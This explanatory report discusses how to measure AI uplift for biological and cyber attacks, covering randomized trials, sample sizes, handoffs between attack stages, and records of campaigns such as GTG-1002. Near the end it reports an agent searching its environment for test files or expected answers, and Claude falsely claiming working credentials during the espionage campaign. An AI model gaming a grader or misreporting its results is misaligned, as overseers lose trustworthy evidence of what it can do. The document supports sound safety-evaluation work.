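The two groups must also be alike. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared one novice using an AI hacking framework with the 29 people who had entered the original competition a year earlier. The novice worked on a reconstruction of the challenges, as part of a study that lasted almost a year. If the novice outperformed the contestants, the reason could be the AI, the extra time or the novice's own talent. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything except the AI, including qualities that nobody measured.

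### What the no-AI arm should have

The group without AI should have whatever the attacker would have without it. That nearly always includes the internet, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats as the most easily accessible alternative to AI. Both groups also need the same time, equipment, target and preparation.

Giving participants internet access without AI is becoming difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that search engines increasingly include AI answers and that participants may use commercial AI tools at home. If an AI raises the completion rate for the chain from 10 to 30 percent, and a quarter of the no-AI arm secretly uses it, that arm's completion rate would be 15 percent (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30). The AI would then appear to double the rate, from 15 to 30 percent, when it actually triples it, from 10 to 30 percent.

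Participants can also affect one another, perhaps by sharing the AI's answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit of randomisation with this in mind, so if people work in teams, testers should randomise whole teams. It also recommends using the same model version throughout.

A no-AI arm can also have too few resources. Blocking email and chat rooms makes sense for a trial about a lone novice, but members of a criminal group can ask each other for help. Once an older AI model is freely available, the realistic alternative to a new model is the old one. A third group that uses the older model would show what the new one adds.

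### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Three of the tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed a core sequence that stood in for making a virus, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous.

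Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. After that, 77 people had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. They could search, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions or send messages, and the researchers blocked AI tools on the devices and the network. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and nobody was supposed to study at home. Four people in the group without AI later admitted using it occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

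Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
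| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The primary outcome, chosen in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Five people in the no-AI arm and four in the AI arm achieved it. The AI users succeeded more often at four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in cell culture, where the AI users also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

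Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks, all but micropipetting, into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, more AI users than internet users completed the step. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning. Active Site's own summary gives the figure as 16 of 17 steps.

The cloning task records come closest to showing a handoff, from planning to procurement. AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than internet users did, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Hong and colleagues note that the models often suggested wrong materials. Apparently, the AI helped people plan faster but didn't make their plans more likely to lead to the right purchase.

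Otherwise, the trial provides little evidence about handoffs. Participants didn't use the product of one task in the next, partly for safety, and they never had to buy anything or set up a laboratory. The 5.2 and 6.6 percent therefore count people who succeeded at three separate tasks. In a real chain, some people would also fail between tasks.

The no-AI arm also shows why multiplying average success rates is risky. Its rates for cloning and virus production multiply to only 2.2 percent, yet 6.6 percent of the group succeeded at both and at cell culture. The same people tended to do well at all three tasks, as in the example of skilled and unskilled attackers.

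### How one trial can show an effect and no effect

In the core sequence, the completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This doesn't establish that AI made no difference, because the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it to about two and a half times what it was without AI. Two more successes in the AI arm would have given it the higher completion rate.

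The steps provide more information because many more people reached them. However, 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps aren't independent. Everyone who completed the fourth step of a task had also completed the first three, so a lead gained at the start can carry through to every later step. The same people also did all the tasks. If the steps were independent, like separate coin tosses, a result that lopsided would be almost impossible by chance.

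To avoid counting the same lead several times, Hong and colleagues used ordinal regression, a method for outcomes that have an order. Each person contributes one result per task, the furthest step reached. The model compares odds, which are the chance of reaching a step divided by the chance of not reaching it, and assumes that AI multiplies them by the same amount at every step of a task:

odds of getting at least that far with AI = odds ratio × odds of getting at least that far without AI

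For each of the four tasks, the model's estimated probability that AI helped (an odds ratio above 1) was between 81 and 96 percent. This is moderate evidence, and the lower end leaves about a one in five chance that AI made no difference to that task or hindered it.

An odds ratio also explains why an effect can be visible early in a task and invisible at the end. If the odds ratio is 1.5, a step that 50 percent of the no-AI arm reaches would be reached by 60 percent of the AI arm, a gain of 10 percentage points. At a step that 6 percent of the no-AI arm reaches, the figure for the AI arm would be 8.7 percent, a gain of only 2.7 points. With fewer than 80 people in each arm, a gain that small is hard to distinguish from chance.

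Alternatively, the AI may really have helped with early steps and not with the last ones. The model can't be used to test this because it assumes the same odds ratio throughout a task. The cloning task, in which the AI users led until the final step, fits either explanation.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a model that uses data from all the tasks to estimate the effect on each, and that allows for differences in people's ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32. They planned this analysis only after the low completion rates were clear, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to a single task, and the effect on a whole chain could be larger. If AI multiplied success by 1.42 at each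 of three tasks in a chain, it would multiply completion by about 2.9.

These results come from the AI models of mid-2025 and people who were still learning to use them. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet users became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill at using them will improve.

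### Trials that grade written plans

Most trials ask participants to write a plan, which experts grade, rather than do laboratory work. Two early examples, both from 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research organisation, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* that one AI model slightly raised the scores of participants' plans and another slightly lowered them, with neither difference significant. The models' refusals hindered participants. OpenAI gave similar work to 50 biology experts and 50 students, half of whom could use GPT-4. Accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students, but neither difference was significant.

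Anthropic later ran trials in which novices planned how to acquire biological weapons. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that these trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's stricter safety level for Claude Opus 4. They also criticize earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with groups of perhaps eight to ten people.

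Anthropic's trials of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 were not much larger. The model's system card, the developer's published report on its abilities and risks, describes a trial in which biologists with doctoral-level training had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better plans than the internet group, reportedly averaging 0.64 against 0.37.

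Graders also checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole plan fail. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these critical failures, and those written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The best plan had two, so none would have worked. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be a notable result, but even that might not mean many working plans. If the 18 failures were independent and equally likely, an average of 1.8 would leave 15 percent of plans with none (0.9^18), and the actual Mythos Preview average of 4.3 would leave 0.7 percent. A model can therefore reduce critical failures considerably while a working plan remains unlikely.

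The system card also describes five runs in which Mythos Preview worked as an agent without a participant. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as people using the model, so the biologists in this trial added little to what the model could do alone.

A second trial, on scenarios for a biological catastrophe, gave ten participants Mythos Preview and apparently had no comparison group, so graders had to judge from the plans how much the model had contributed. They found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. This is reassuring about the plans, but it doesn't measure uplift.

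Later evidence is more worrying but no easier to assess. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also concluded, with less confidence than for earlier models, that the model had not reached Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that Anthropic's similar conclusion about the next version depends mostly on evaluations by human experts, possibly fewer than ten.

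A written plan for a chain that crosses domains has a further weakness, because nobody has to carry it out. The author can write that a supplier will deliver the right equipment, and the grader may find this plausible, but neither will learn what happens when the wrong equipment arrives. Anthropic itself stresses that a large gap between writing a plan and carrying it out would remain even if the plan got full marks.

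### Large gains on separate computer tasks

The largest gains come from tasks that people can finish at a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave novices tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with either AI or only the internet, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest ones. AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, or to about three and a half times the level without it. Zhang and colleagues describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio.

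On one test of practical virology knowledge, the average score was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without. On three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, the AI users even outscored experts who had only the internet. But they usually did worse than the AI models working alone, which suggests that they often failed to get or accept the models' best answers.

The models were from roughly the same period as those in the Active Site trial, so newer AI doesn't explain the difference between a gain of this size and the trial's uncertain 1.42-fold improvement. The tasks were different, though. Benchmark participants received a complete question and were done once they submitted an answer, while laboratory participants had to notice that something had gone wrong, work out why and physically try again. Neither study joined its tasks into a chain, so comparing them contrasts answering questions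 with doing laboratory work and doesn't measure what happens at handoffs.

One of Zhang and colleagues' longer tasks is an exception to the pattern. On Long-Form Virology, an extended design task, people with AI scored 0.534 and people without it scored 0.582, a difference that could easily be chance. This is weak evidence that AI stops helping once tasks become long. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, which removed much of the searching that AI might have sped up, and they had accidentally left out part of the instructions. Some models also refused to help.

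The study had other limitations. Ten people answered most of the short questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and only the 47 who did the longer tasks were randomly assigned. Still, the gains on several benchmarks were so large that these flaws probably don't explain all of them.

### Separating help within stages from help at handoffs

A trial with two groups can measure whether AI helps more people complete the whole chain, but not whether it helps within the stages or at the handoffs between them. A two-by-two trial can separate these effects by using four groups: one with no AI, one with AI only during the stages, one with AI only at the handoffs, and one with AI throughout.

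Suppose AI multiplies the combined success rate of the stages in the four-stage example by 1.5 and doubles the share of that success that remains after the handoffs. The groups would then complete the chain at these rates.

| | No AI at handoffs | AI at handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| No AI within stages | 6.2% | 12.4% |
| AI within stages | 9.3% | 18.7% |

Comparing the columns gives the effect of AI at the handoffs, and comparing the rows gives its effect within the stages. The interaction measures whether one kind of help changes the value of the other. Because success multiplies along a chain, testers should calculate it as a ratio:

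interaction = (rate with both × rate with neither) / (rate with stages only × rate with handoffs only)

Here the ratio is 18.7 × 6.2 / (9.3 × 12.4), which is 1 apart from rounding. Giving people AI at the handoffs doubles completion whether or not they also have it within the stages.

If the group with AI throughout completed 25 percent of its attempts instead, the interaction would be about 1.3. The two kinds of help would reinforce each other, perhaps because the AI kept details from one stage that it needed for the next. If that group completed only 12.4 percent, the interaction would be about 0.67, and AI within the stages would add nothing for people who already had it at the handoffs. That could happen if the AI missed its own mistakes when it checked a stage's output.

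It is hard to predict which of these would occur. Experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic widely agreed that it helped most where the user knew least. That would make it especially useful at handoffs, where one side is usually outside the attacker's own field. But one of the experts cautioned that people may be worse at spotting the model's errors in fields they don't know, so the AI could seem more helpful at a handoff than it was.

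The main practical difficulty is keeping the two kinds of help separate. Someone allowed to use AI only to check a purchase might also ask it how to carry out the intrusion, and someone who used it during the purchase will remember its advice afterwards. Testers would have to list the integration steps before the trial, provide AI for those steps on separate devices, and read the logs to see what participants asked. None of the trials described here used this design.

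### Why testers shouldn't compare only the survivors

In an ordinary trial with two groups, comparing their chained success rates at each stage is biased, even if the original assignment was random, because the AI can change who reaches the later stages.

A hypothetical two-stage trial has 1,000 people with AI and 1,000 without, and each group is half skilled and half unskilled. Without AI, skilled people pass the first stage 80 percent of the time and unskilled people 20 percent. With AI, these rates rise to 90 and 70 percent. The AI has no effect at the second stage, where skilled people in both groups pass 80 percent of the time and unskilled people 20 percent.

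| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people who pass stage 1 | 400 | 450 |
| Unskilled people who pass stage 1 | 100 | 350 |
| Total who reach stage 2 | 500 | 800 |
| Total who pass stage 2 | 340 | 430 |
| Success rate among those who reach stage 2 | 68% | 54% |
| Success rate among all who started | 34% | 43% |

AI's only real effect was to bring more unskilled people to the second stage, which makes it seem to reduce success among those who get there from 68 to 54 percent. Even if AI also raised the unskilled group's success rate at that stage from 20 to 35 percent, overall success among people who reached it would still be lower with AI (60 percent) than without it. The bias can also go the other way. An AI that mainly helped skilled people through the first stage would seem to help at the second even if it had no effect there.

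The Active Site trial contains a possible example. Nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture, so the published counts show how many of those who produced the virus had also succeeded at cloning. It was 5 of 9 in the no-AI arm and 4 of 14 in the AI arm. The share may be lower in the AI arm because AI helped some weaker participants produce the virus, rather than because it made people worse at cloning. With so few people, the difference could also be chance. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate AI's effect on each task, because some tasks required success at others and participants could choose which to attempt.

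Leaving out people who drop out can cause the same problem. In the trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not completing. AI users' lead in cell culture was 14 percentage points and not quite statistically significant among all 153 participants, but 17 points and significant among the 128 who remained. The comparison of all 153 is safer because it preserves the random assignment. The comparison of the 128 does not, so it could be wrong if the AI affected who stayed.

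Testers can avoid the bias by dividing the number of people in each group who pass a given step by the number who started. Comparing the two groups' shares is then a fair measure of AI's effect on getting that far. In the invented example, the shares are 80 and 50 percent for the first stage, and 43 and 34 percent for both stages.

### A fresh start at every stage

To measure AI's effect on a later stage separately, testers can randomly reassign people to work with or without AI when that stage begins. Everyone takes part, including those who failed the previous stage, and starts from the same standard input. The two groups are then equally skilled on average. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a similar structure, in which participants attempt every segment of a procedure whether or not they passed the one before. They don't propose reassigning people for each segment, but that would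 be easy to add.

To measure the handoff as well, testers can make a second random choice and give some people an output that an earlier participant really produced. For the intrusion in the four-stage example, the results might look like this:

| | From a standard input | From a real purchase | Handoff ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| With AI | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

AI raises success on real purchases from 0.24 to 0.45, a factor of 1.875. Part of the gain comes from intrusion, which improves by a factor of 1.25 (0.75 / 0.60). The rest comes from coping better with an imperfect input, which raises the handoff ratio by a factor of 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4).

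For this comparison to be fair, both groups must receive purchases from the same pool. The comparison then misses any improvement AI could make to the purchases themselves. Testers could measure that by keeping two pools, one from buyers who used AI and one from buyers who didn't, and assigning those at random too.

The design has two drawbacks. A person who receives someone else's purchase doesn't know why the buyer chose it, whereas a lone attacker would. Participants also keep what they learned from AI in earlier stages. The new assignment spreads that knowledge evenly between the groups, but it makes the no-AI group more capable than people who had never used AI. A trial of this kind therefore works best alongside a smaller one in which each person goes through the whole chain.

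### How many people a trial needs

Full completion is the most relevant outcome and the most expensive to measure. The number of people required depends on the completion rate without AI (p1) and with it (p2). For a test that would wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time when there was none, and would detect a real one 80 percent of the time, the usual approximation is

people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / (p1 − p2)²

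The 80 percent is the trial's power. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5 and 80 percent. To distinguish a completion rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent, testers need about 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or 432 people per arm. AI doubles the completion rate in every row of the table, but the number of people needed grows quickly as success becomes rarer.

| Completion without AI | Completion with AI | People per arm |
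|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 79 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |

Active Site's trial had about 76 people per arm, enough to detect a rise from 5 to roughly 20 percent but not a doubling from 5 to 10 percent. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and 75 people per arm would have been more than enough to detect that difference. Forecasters also expected much higher success rates than the trial found. Detecting a doubling would take 432 people per arm, which on the same schedule would require up to 135,000 hours of participants' time, compared with about 24,000 for the original trial.

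*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that new causal claims meet a significance threshold of 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent, which would raise the required sample from 432 to about 733. A two-by-two trial is efficient for estimating main effects because every participant contributes to both comparisons. In the example, if AI at the handoffs doubles completion, about 150 people per arm would be enough to detect it. Detecting an interaction of the same size, a ratio of 2, would take about 550 per arm.

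Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from their pilot that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, because people vary so much and outcomes are hard to measure. They prefer to collect detailed observations at key points. Such observations are the best way to learn how AI helps or misleads people, for instance when an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press red buttons that didn't exist. But observing ten people can't establish whether AI raises completion from 5 to 10 percent, and variation between people is a reason to study larger groups.

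They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any uplift stands out. That works if the uplift is large. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 1 to 20 percent would take only 37 people per arm. If AI only doubles a 1 percent success rate, the trial would need to be too large to run.

Partial scores are the usual remedy. A rise from 5 to 10 percent is an odds ratio of about 2.1. At a milestone that half of the no-AI arm reaches, the same odds ratio would raise success to 68 percent, and detecting that rise would take only about 115 people per arm. Active Site similarly attributes its clearer results on tasks and steps to success rates closer to 50 percent. This was true of cell culture, but fewer than one in five people in either arm succeeded at cloning, virus production or RNA quantification, so scoring individual tasks solved only part of the problem.

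A milestone measures partial progress rather than completion, and it has the faults that partial scores have in any test. The reduction from 432 to 115 holds only if AI helps as much at the end of the chain as in the middle. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further are more likely to finish eventually, which is plausible, but their trial ended before anyone could check. Their data on materials show how an early lead can disappear within a few steps. The testers would have reported uplift if their milestone had been the first request, but probably none if it had been the first correct request.

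Testers should therefore choose the milestones before the trial and place them after the handoffs, where an output has proved useful to the next stage. Fewer people will reach such a milestone than one placed just before the handoff, so the trial must be larger. In the four-stage example, 43 percent of attempts complete the purchase and 10 percent get through the intrusion. Detecting a doubling of that 10 percent rate would take about 190 people per arm, which is more than the 115 needed for a midpoint milestone but less than half the number needed for a completion rate of 5 percent.

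## Handoffs that cannot be tested for real

Testers can place a milestone after a handoff only if they can let the handoff happen. For a network intrusion they usually can, because the owner of the target network can agree to the attack. A realistic test of the handoff from fundraising to procurement, however, would need illicit money, a real supplier and an order for goods the buyer may not lawfully have. The supplier and its bank haven't agreed to take part, and warning them would change how they respond. A successful test of the handoff from design to production would create the dangerous object.

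Testers therefore rely on substitutes that each preserve a different part of the handoff: harmless equivalents, simulated suppliers and institutions, written plans, and records of real attacks.

### A laboratory robot as a harmless equivalent

A harmless equivalent keeps the physical work but changes what it produces. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) used one to study a handoff from software to a laboratory. In one task, an AI agent must program a liquid-handling robot, a machine that moves small measured volumes between containers, to carry out a routine procedure for joining pieces of DNA.

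Most of the testing was in simulation, where an automatic grader gave partial credit for details such as correct volumes. Eight models attempted the task ten times each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores in every run. Nine human experts, who had up to five hours each and no AI, averaged 0.20 out of 1. Liu and colleagues suspect the experts could have done better, since some made programming errors and none got early feedback.

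They then ran three experiments on a real robot, using programs written by o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model. A human assistant gave the model the instructions from a commercial kit, photographs of the robot's work surface, and the positions and concentrations of the materials. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. If the program failed to start, the assistant passed back the exact error message and the model corrected it. Once the program ran, nobody changed it. In all three experiments, sequencing confirmed that the DNA matched the design.

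This is direct evidence that a model's output can remain usable when the work moves from code to physical tasks. But a process that works only half the time would still succeed three times in a row in one case out of eight. The assistant did part of the integration step by describing the equipment to the model and relaying errors. Because the materials came from a kit, a bad purchase couldn't have made the experiments fail.

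The model did better with the real robot than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model didn't always check its work thoroughly in the simulator, whereas with the real robot the assistant kept trying the program until the errors were gone. A handoff ratio calculated from these results could exceed 1, but that would reflect the extra feedback. A fair comparison would give the model the same error messages and count complete successes in both settings.

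Another ABC-Bench task ends with a design, before anyone places an order. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Beam, a model that anyone can download, passed the automatic checks in 23 of 28 completed attempts at this task. Reflection AI cautions that passing them does not establish that a supplier would accept the order or that the design would work in a laboratory. A purchase and a delivery would normally come between the design task and the robot task, and the benchmark covers neither. Liu and colleagues list purchasing among the abilities that future tasks could test.

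### Real and simulated suppliers

Testers can study purchasing with real suppliers if the goods are ordinary. Reflection AI and Andon Labs, which evaluates the behavior of autonomous AI systems, set up a test in which Beam runs a vending business in the cafeteria of Reflection AI's New York office. Beam has to find suppliers, order stock and arrange deliveries within a budget. The suppliers are real businesses, so they can ask questions, deliver late or decline an order for reasons that no tester planned.

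The test preserves that unpredictable part of the procurement handoff, but a supplier has little reason to be suspicious of an order for a vending business. People also have to approve bank transfers, so the test doesn't show whether Beam could manage payments alone. Reflection AI set up the test to study Beam's autonomy, and measuring the handoff would require a separate record of which orders failed and why.

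A designer can make a simulated supplier as suspicious as they want, but it will refuse orders only for reasons they foresaw. It might reject any buyer without a licence, much as the receiving end in SkillHorizon's simulated businesses rejected work that broke its rules. Suppose real suppliers would turn down 40 percent of a buyer's orders, half under written rules and half because an employee felt uneasy. A simulation with only the written rules would turn down 20 percent, so the buyer's success rate would appear to be 80 percent instead of 60.

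Testers could instead have an AI model play the supplier. Reflection AI used a similar method to test whether Beam would undermine human control, with a second model simulating every tool and service for up to 60 turns. A simulated supplier can respond to unanticipated requests, but it may be more trusting than a real one. Testers could partly check for this by comparing its decisions with those of real suppliers on lawful orders.

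Simulation also lets testers include equipment that would be dangerous to attack in reality, as AISI does in Cooling Tower, but the simulated equipment can fail only in ways that the simulation's designers programmed.

An AI agent may also try to satisfy the grader rather than do the task. During the design task, Beam searched its environment for files that might contain tests or expected answers. It found nothing useful, and several models that searched less scored higher. Still, an agent that works to satisfy the grader may produce something that only the grader would accept.

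### What a written plan preserves

A written plan can still test the reasoning at a handoff. It shows whether the author knows what the next stage needs, and an expert can spot a purchase that wouldn't suit the later work. But the author never has to replan, because no supplier actually refuses an order.

Reflection AI acknowledges similar gaps in its own trial, in which 20 novices wrote laboratory plans with help from one of two AI models. The trial did not measure laboratory skill, troubleshooting, or access to materials and equipment. Graders could partly fill these gaps by telling participants halfway through that a supplier has refused an order or sent the wrong item, then asking them to revise the plan. This would test replanning, but only for problems the graders had thought of.

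### The GTG-1002 campaign

Records of real attacks include opponents who weren't knowingly taking part in a test. One of the best documented is GTG-1002, the espionage campaign in which operators had to check an AI model's false findings. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025.

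Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. In the post that accompanied the full report, Anthropic put the number of critical decision points for people at "perhaps 4-6" per campaign. The full report describes where people were involved:

| Point in the campaign | What people did |
|---|---|
| Start | Chose the targets and set up the AI's role |
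| From reconnaissance to exploitation | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| From stolen credentials to further access | Reviewed the credentials and authorised their use on especially sensitive systems |
| From collecting data to removing it | Approved what to take |

Apart from the initial setup, people mostly worked at the transitions between steps. These were all within network intrusion, so they weren't handoffs between domains. The nearest thing to a handoff came afterwards, when the group apparently passed its access to other teams. The AI had written detailed records of the intrusion, which made it easier for one operator to take over from another. Those records are evidence that an AI can do an integration step, but Anthropic doesn't report how well the other teams could use them.

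People spent little time on the work. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a flaw, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the example of extracting a database, the AI worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Even with the longest human time and the shortest AI time, the person's share of the total would be only about 14 percent in either example.

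A person can be essential to a campaign even if the AI does 90 percent of the work. Suppose a campaign has five decision points, each with a 30 percent chance of an error that would end the campaign if nobody caught it. If a person catches every error, all campaigns get past these points. Without that person, only about 17 percent do (0.7^5).

### Counting interventions by stage and handoff

To learn more from such a record, an investigator could note four things about every human intervention: where in the chain it happened, what the person did, how long it took, and whether it changed what went forward. The last is particularly important. Suppose 100 outputs reach a handoff, and a person reviews them all, passes 70 unchanged, corrects 20 and rejects 10. Counting every review as an intervention gives 100, which suggests that the AI never manages the handoff alone, while counting only corrections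 and rejections gives 30. If the person's judgement was always right, the AI's output was good enough 70 percent of the time.

Anthropic's four to six decision points are closer to a count of reviews. Anthropic doesn't report how often people rejected or corrected the AI's work, though they must have done so, because Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* adds that checking these claims slowed the campaign. Some approvals may also have had nothing to do with the AI's reliability, since an operator might insist on approving a risky action even if the AI had never made a mistake.

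The investigator should also divide the number of corrections at each handoff by the number of outputs that reached it. Five corrections at a handoff that ten outputs reached indicate more trouble than 20 corrections at one that 100 outputs reached. Without this step, late handoffs would look easy because few outputs got that far.

Lists of attack techniques are a poor substitute for such counts. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. One attacker, GTG-1002, received the highest possible score on Anthropic's risk scale, yet its 30 techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software that let the AI link techniques, for which ATT&CK had no codes. The risk score also includes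 the attacker's profile and the harm done, so it can't establish that linking was the cause. But a record of the techniques alone would still omit the transitions between them.

### Why records of attacks can mislead

Investigators can study only the attacks that someone detects. Anthropic says GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, so attackers who use AI more sparingly may be less likely to appear in the record. Suppose half of all campaigns use AI heavily and half use it lightly, and a developer detects 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. Heavy users would then make up 80 percent of the known cases. Guru and colleagues narrowed their sample further by choosing accounts detailed enough to map.

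There is also no comparison case without AI. GTG-1002 was a well-resourced group that relied mostly on ordinary, publicly available hacking tools, and it might have broken into the same organisations without AI, only more slowly. The AI made requests faster than people could, which is good evidence that it sped the group up but much weaker evidence that it helped the group succeed more often.

Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. MITRE has added the campaign to ATT&CK, but the entry closely follows Anthropic's account and so provides little independent confirmation. The day after publishing its post, Anthropic corrected its figure for the AI's peak activity from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Outsiders without access to the logs would have struggled to find this error.

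Anthropic could also see only what happened on its own service. If it estimated from its logs that the AI did 90 hours of work and people did 10, but people had done another 50 hours elsewhere, the AI's true share would be 60 percent instead of 90. Work done by other AI systems could be missing too. Irregular points out that attackers can spread their work across several AI providers, so each sees only a fragment.

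### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several later operations. Three are relevant to handoffs, but Anthropic doesn't report the AI's share of the work or the number of human decisions for any of them. It also warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

The closest case to GTG-1002 is GTG-20006, an espionage operation that Anthropic links to Russia. The group used AI at every stage, from reconnaissance to organising the stolen data. In its phishing work, the human operator stepped in mainly to refine the AI's instructions. This suggests a different role from approving each transition, and counting approvals would not capture that role.

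GTG-27006 involves procurement, a domain that tests usually leave out. A procurement manager in Russia used Claude to look for suppliers, draft requests for quotes and prepare tender documents for military and civilian goods. Anthropic says such activity is hard to identify because each request looks mundane on its own. The record is good evidence of what the manager asked the AI to do, but much weaker evidence about the handoff, because Anthropic doesn't report how many suppliers refused, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

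In the third case, GTG-87001, a group in Yemen used Claude to develop software for a guided rocket and then test-fired one. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group returned to Claude to find out why. Investigators could therefore see the failure and the start of an attempt to repair it, which a written plan would not have shown. They still couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the software, the hardware or the way the group combined them.

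### The dispute over biological risk evaluations

The untested handoffs are central to a dispute about biological weapons, a risk that developers have tested for mostly with question sets and written plans. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the AI research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the tests used by eight AI developers. Automatically graded questions made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological risk tests and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. A low score on such questions is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but Ho and Berg consider a high score very ambiguous. By mid-2025, models scored close to the maximum on most of the public question sets.

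Sceptics argue that these tests miss two obstacles to turning a plan into physical work, the need for hands-on skill and the need for access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg agree that text-based tests cover these obstacles poorly, but think sceptics may exaggerate them. Virology experts don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above other difficulties, and many people already have access to laboratories. Some practical knowledge can also be put into words, so good answers to troubleshooting questions should make a sceptic at least somewhat more concerned.

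Laboratory trials would help, but Ho and Berg expect them to leave some of the dispute unresolved. A trial can overestimate the risk if it supplies facilities that an attacker would have to obtain, and underestimate it if an attacker would have more time and motivation than the participants. Active Site's later trial provided a laboratory for eight weeks, so both biases could have affected its results.

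Ho and Berg also complain that developers publish too little for outsiders to judge the tests. In one of Anthropic's trials, people with only the internet scored 25 percent, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline, which taken literally is 125 percent. Ho and Berg accept that some details could help attackers but doubt that this explains all the omissions. They also note that developers have an incentive to test too little.

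Despite these criticisms, Ho and Berg largely agreed with Anthropic's 2025 decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They thought the tests made it plausible that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, though they didn't consider the tests strong evidence of this. Anthropic called the decision "precautionary and provisional" and said it could no longer clearly rule out the risk.

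These positions are compatible because a safeguard can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose stricter safeguards do 1 unit of harm and would prevent 1,000 units if the model is dangerous. They are worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 0.1 percent, and a small trial of written plans can't show that it is lower. But this reasoning could justify restricting almost any capable model, since some handoff will always remain untested. The decision should therefore also take into account the harm safeguards do, including the legitimate research they block.

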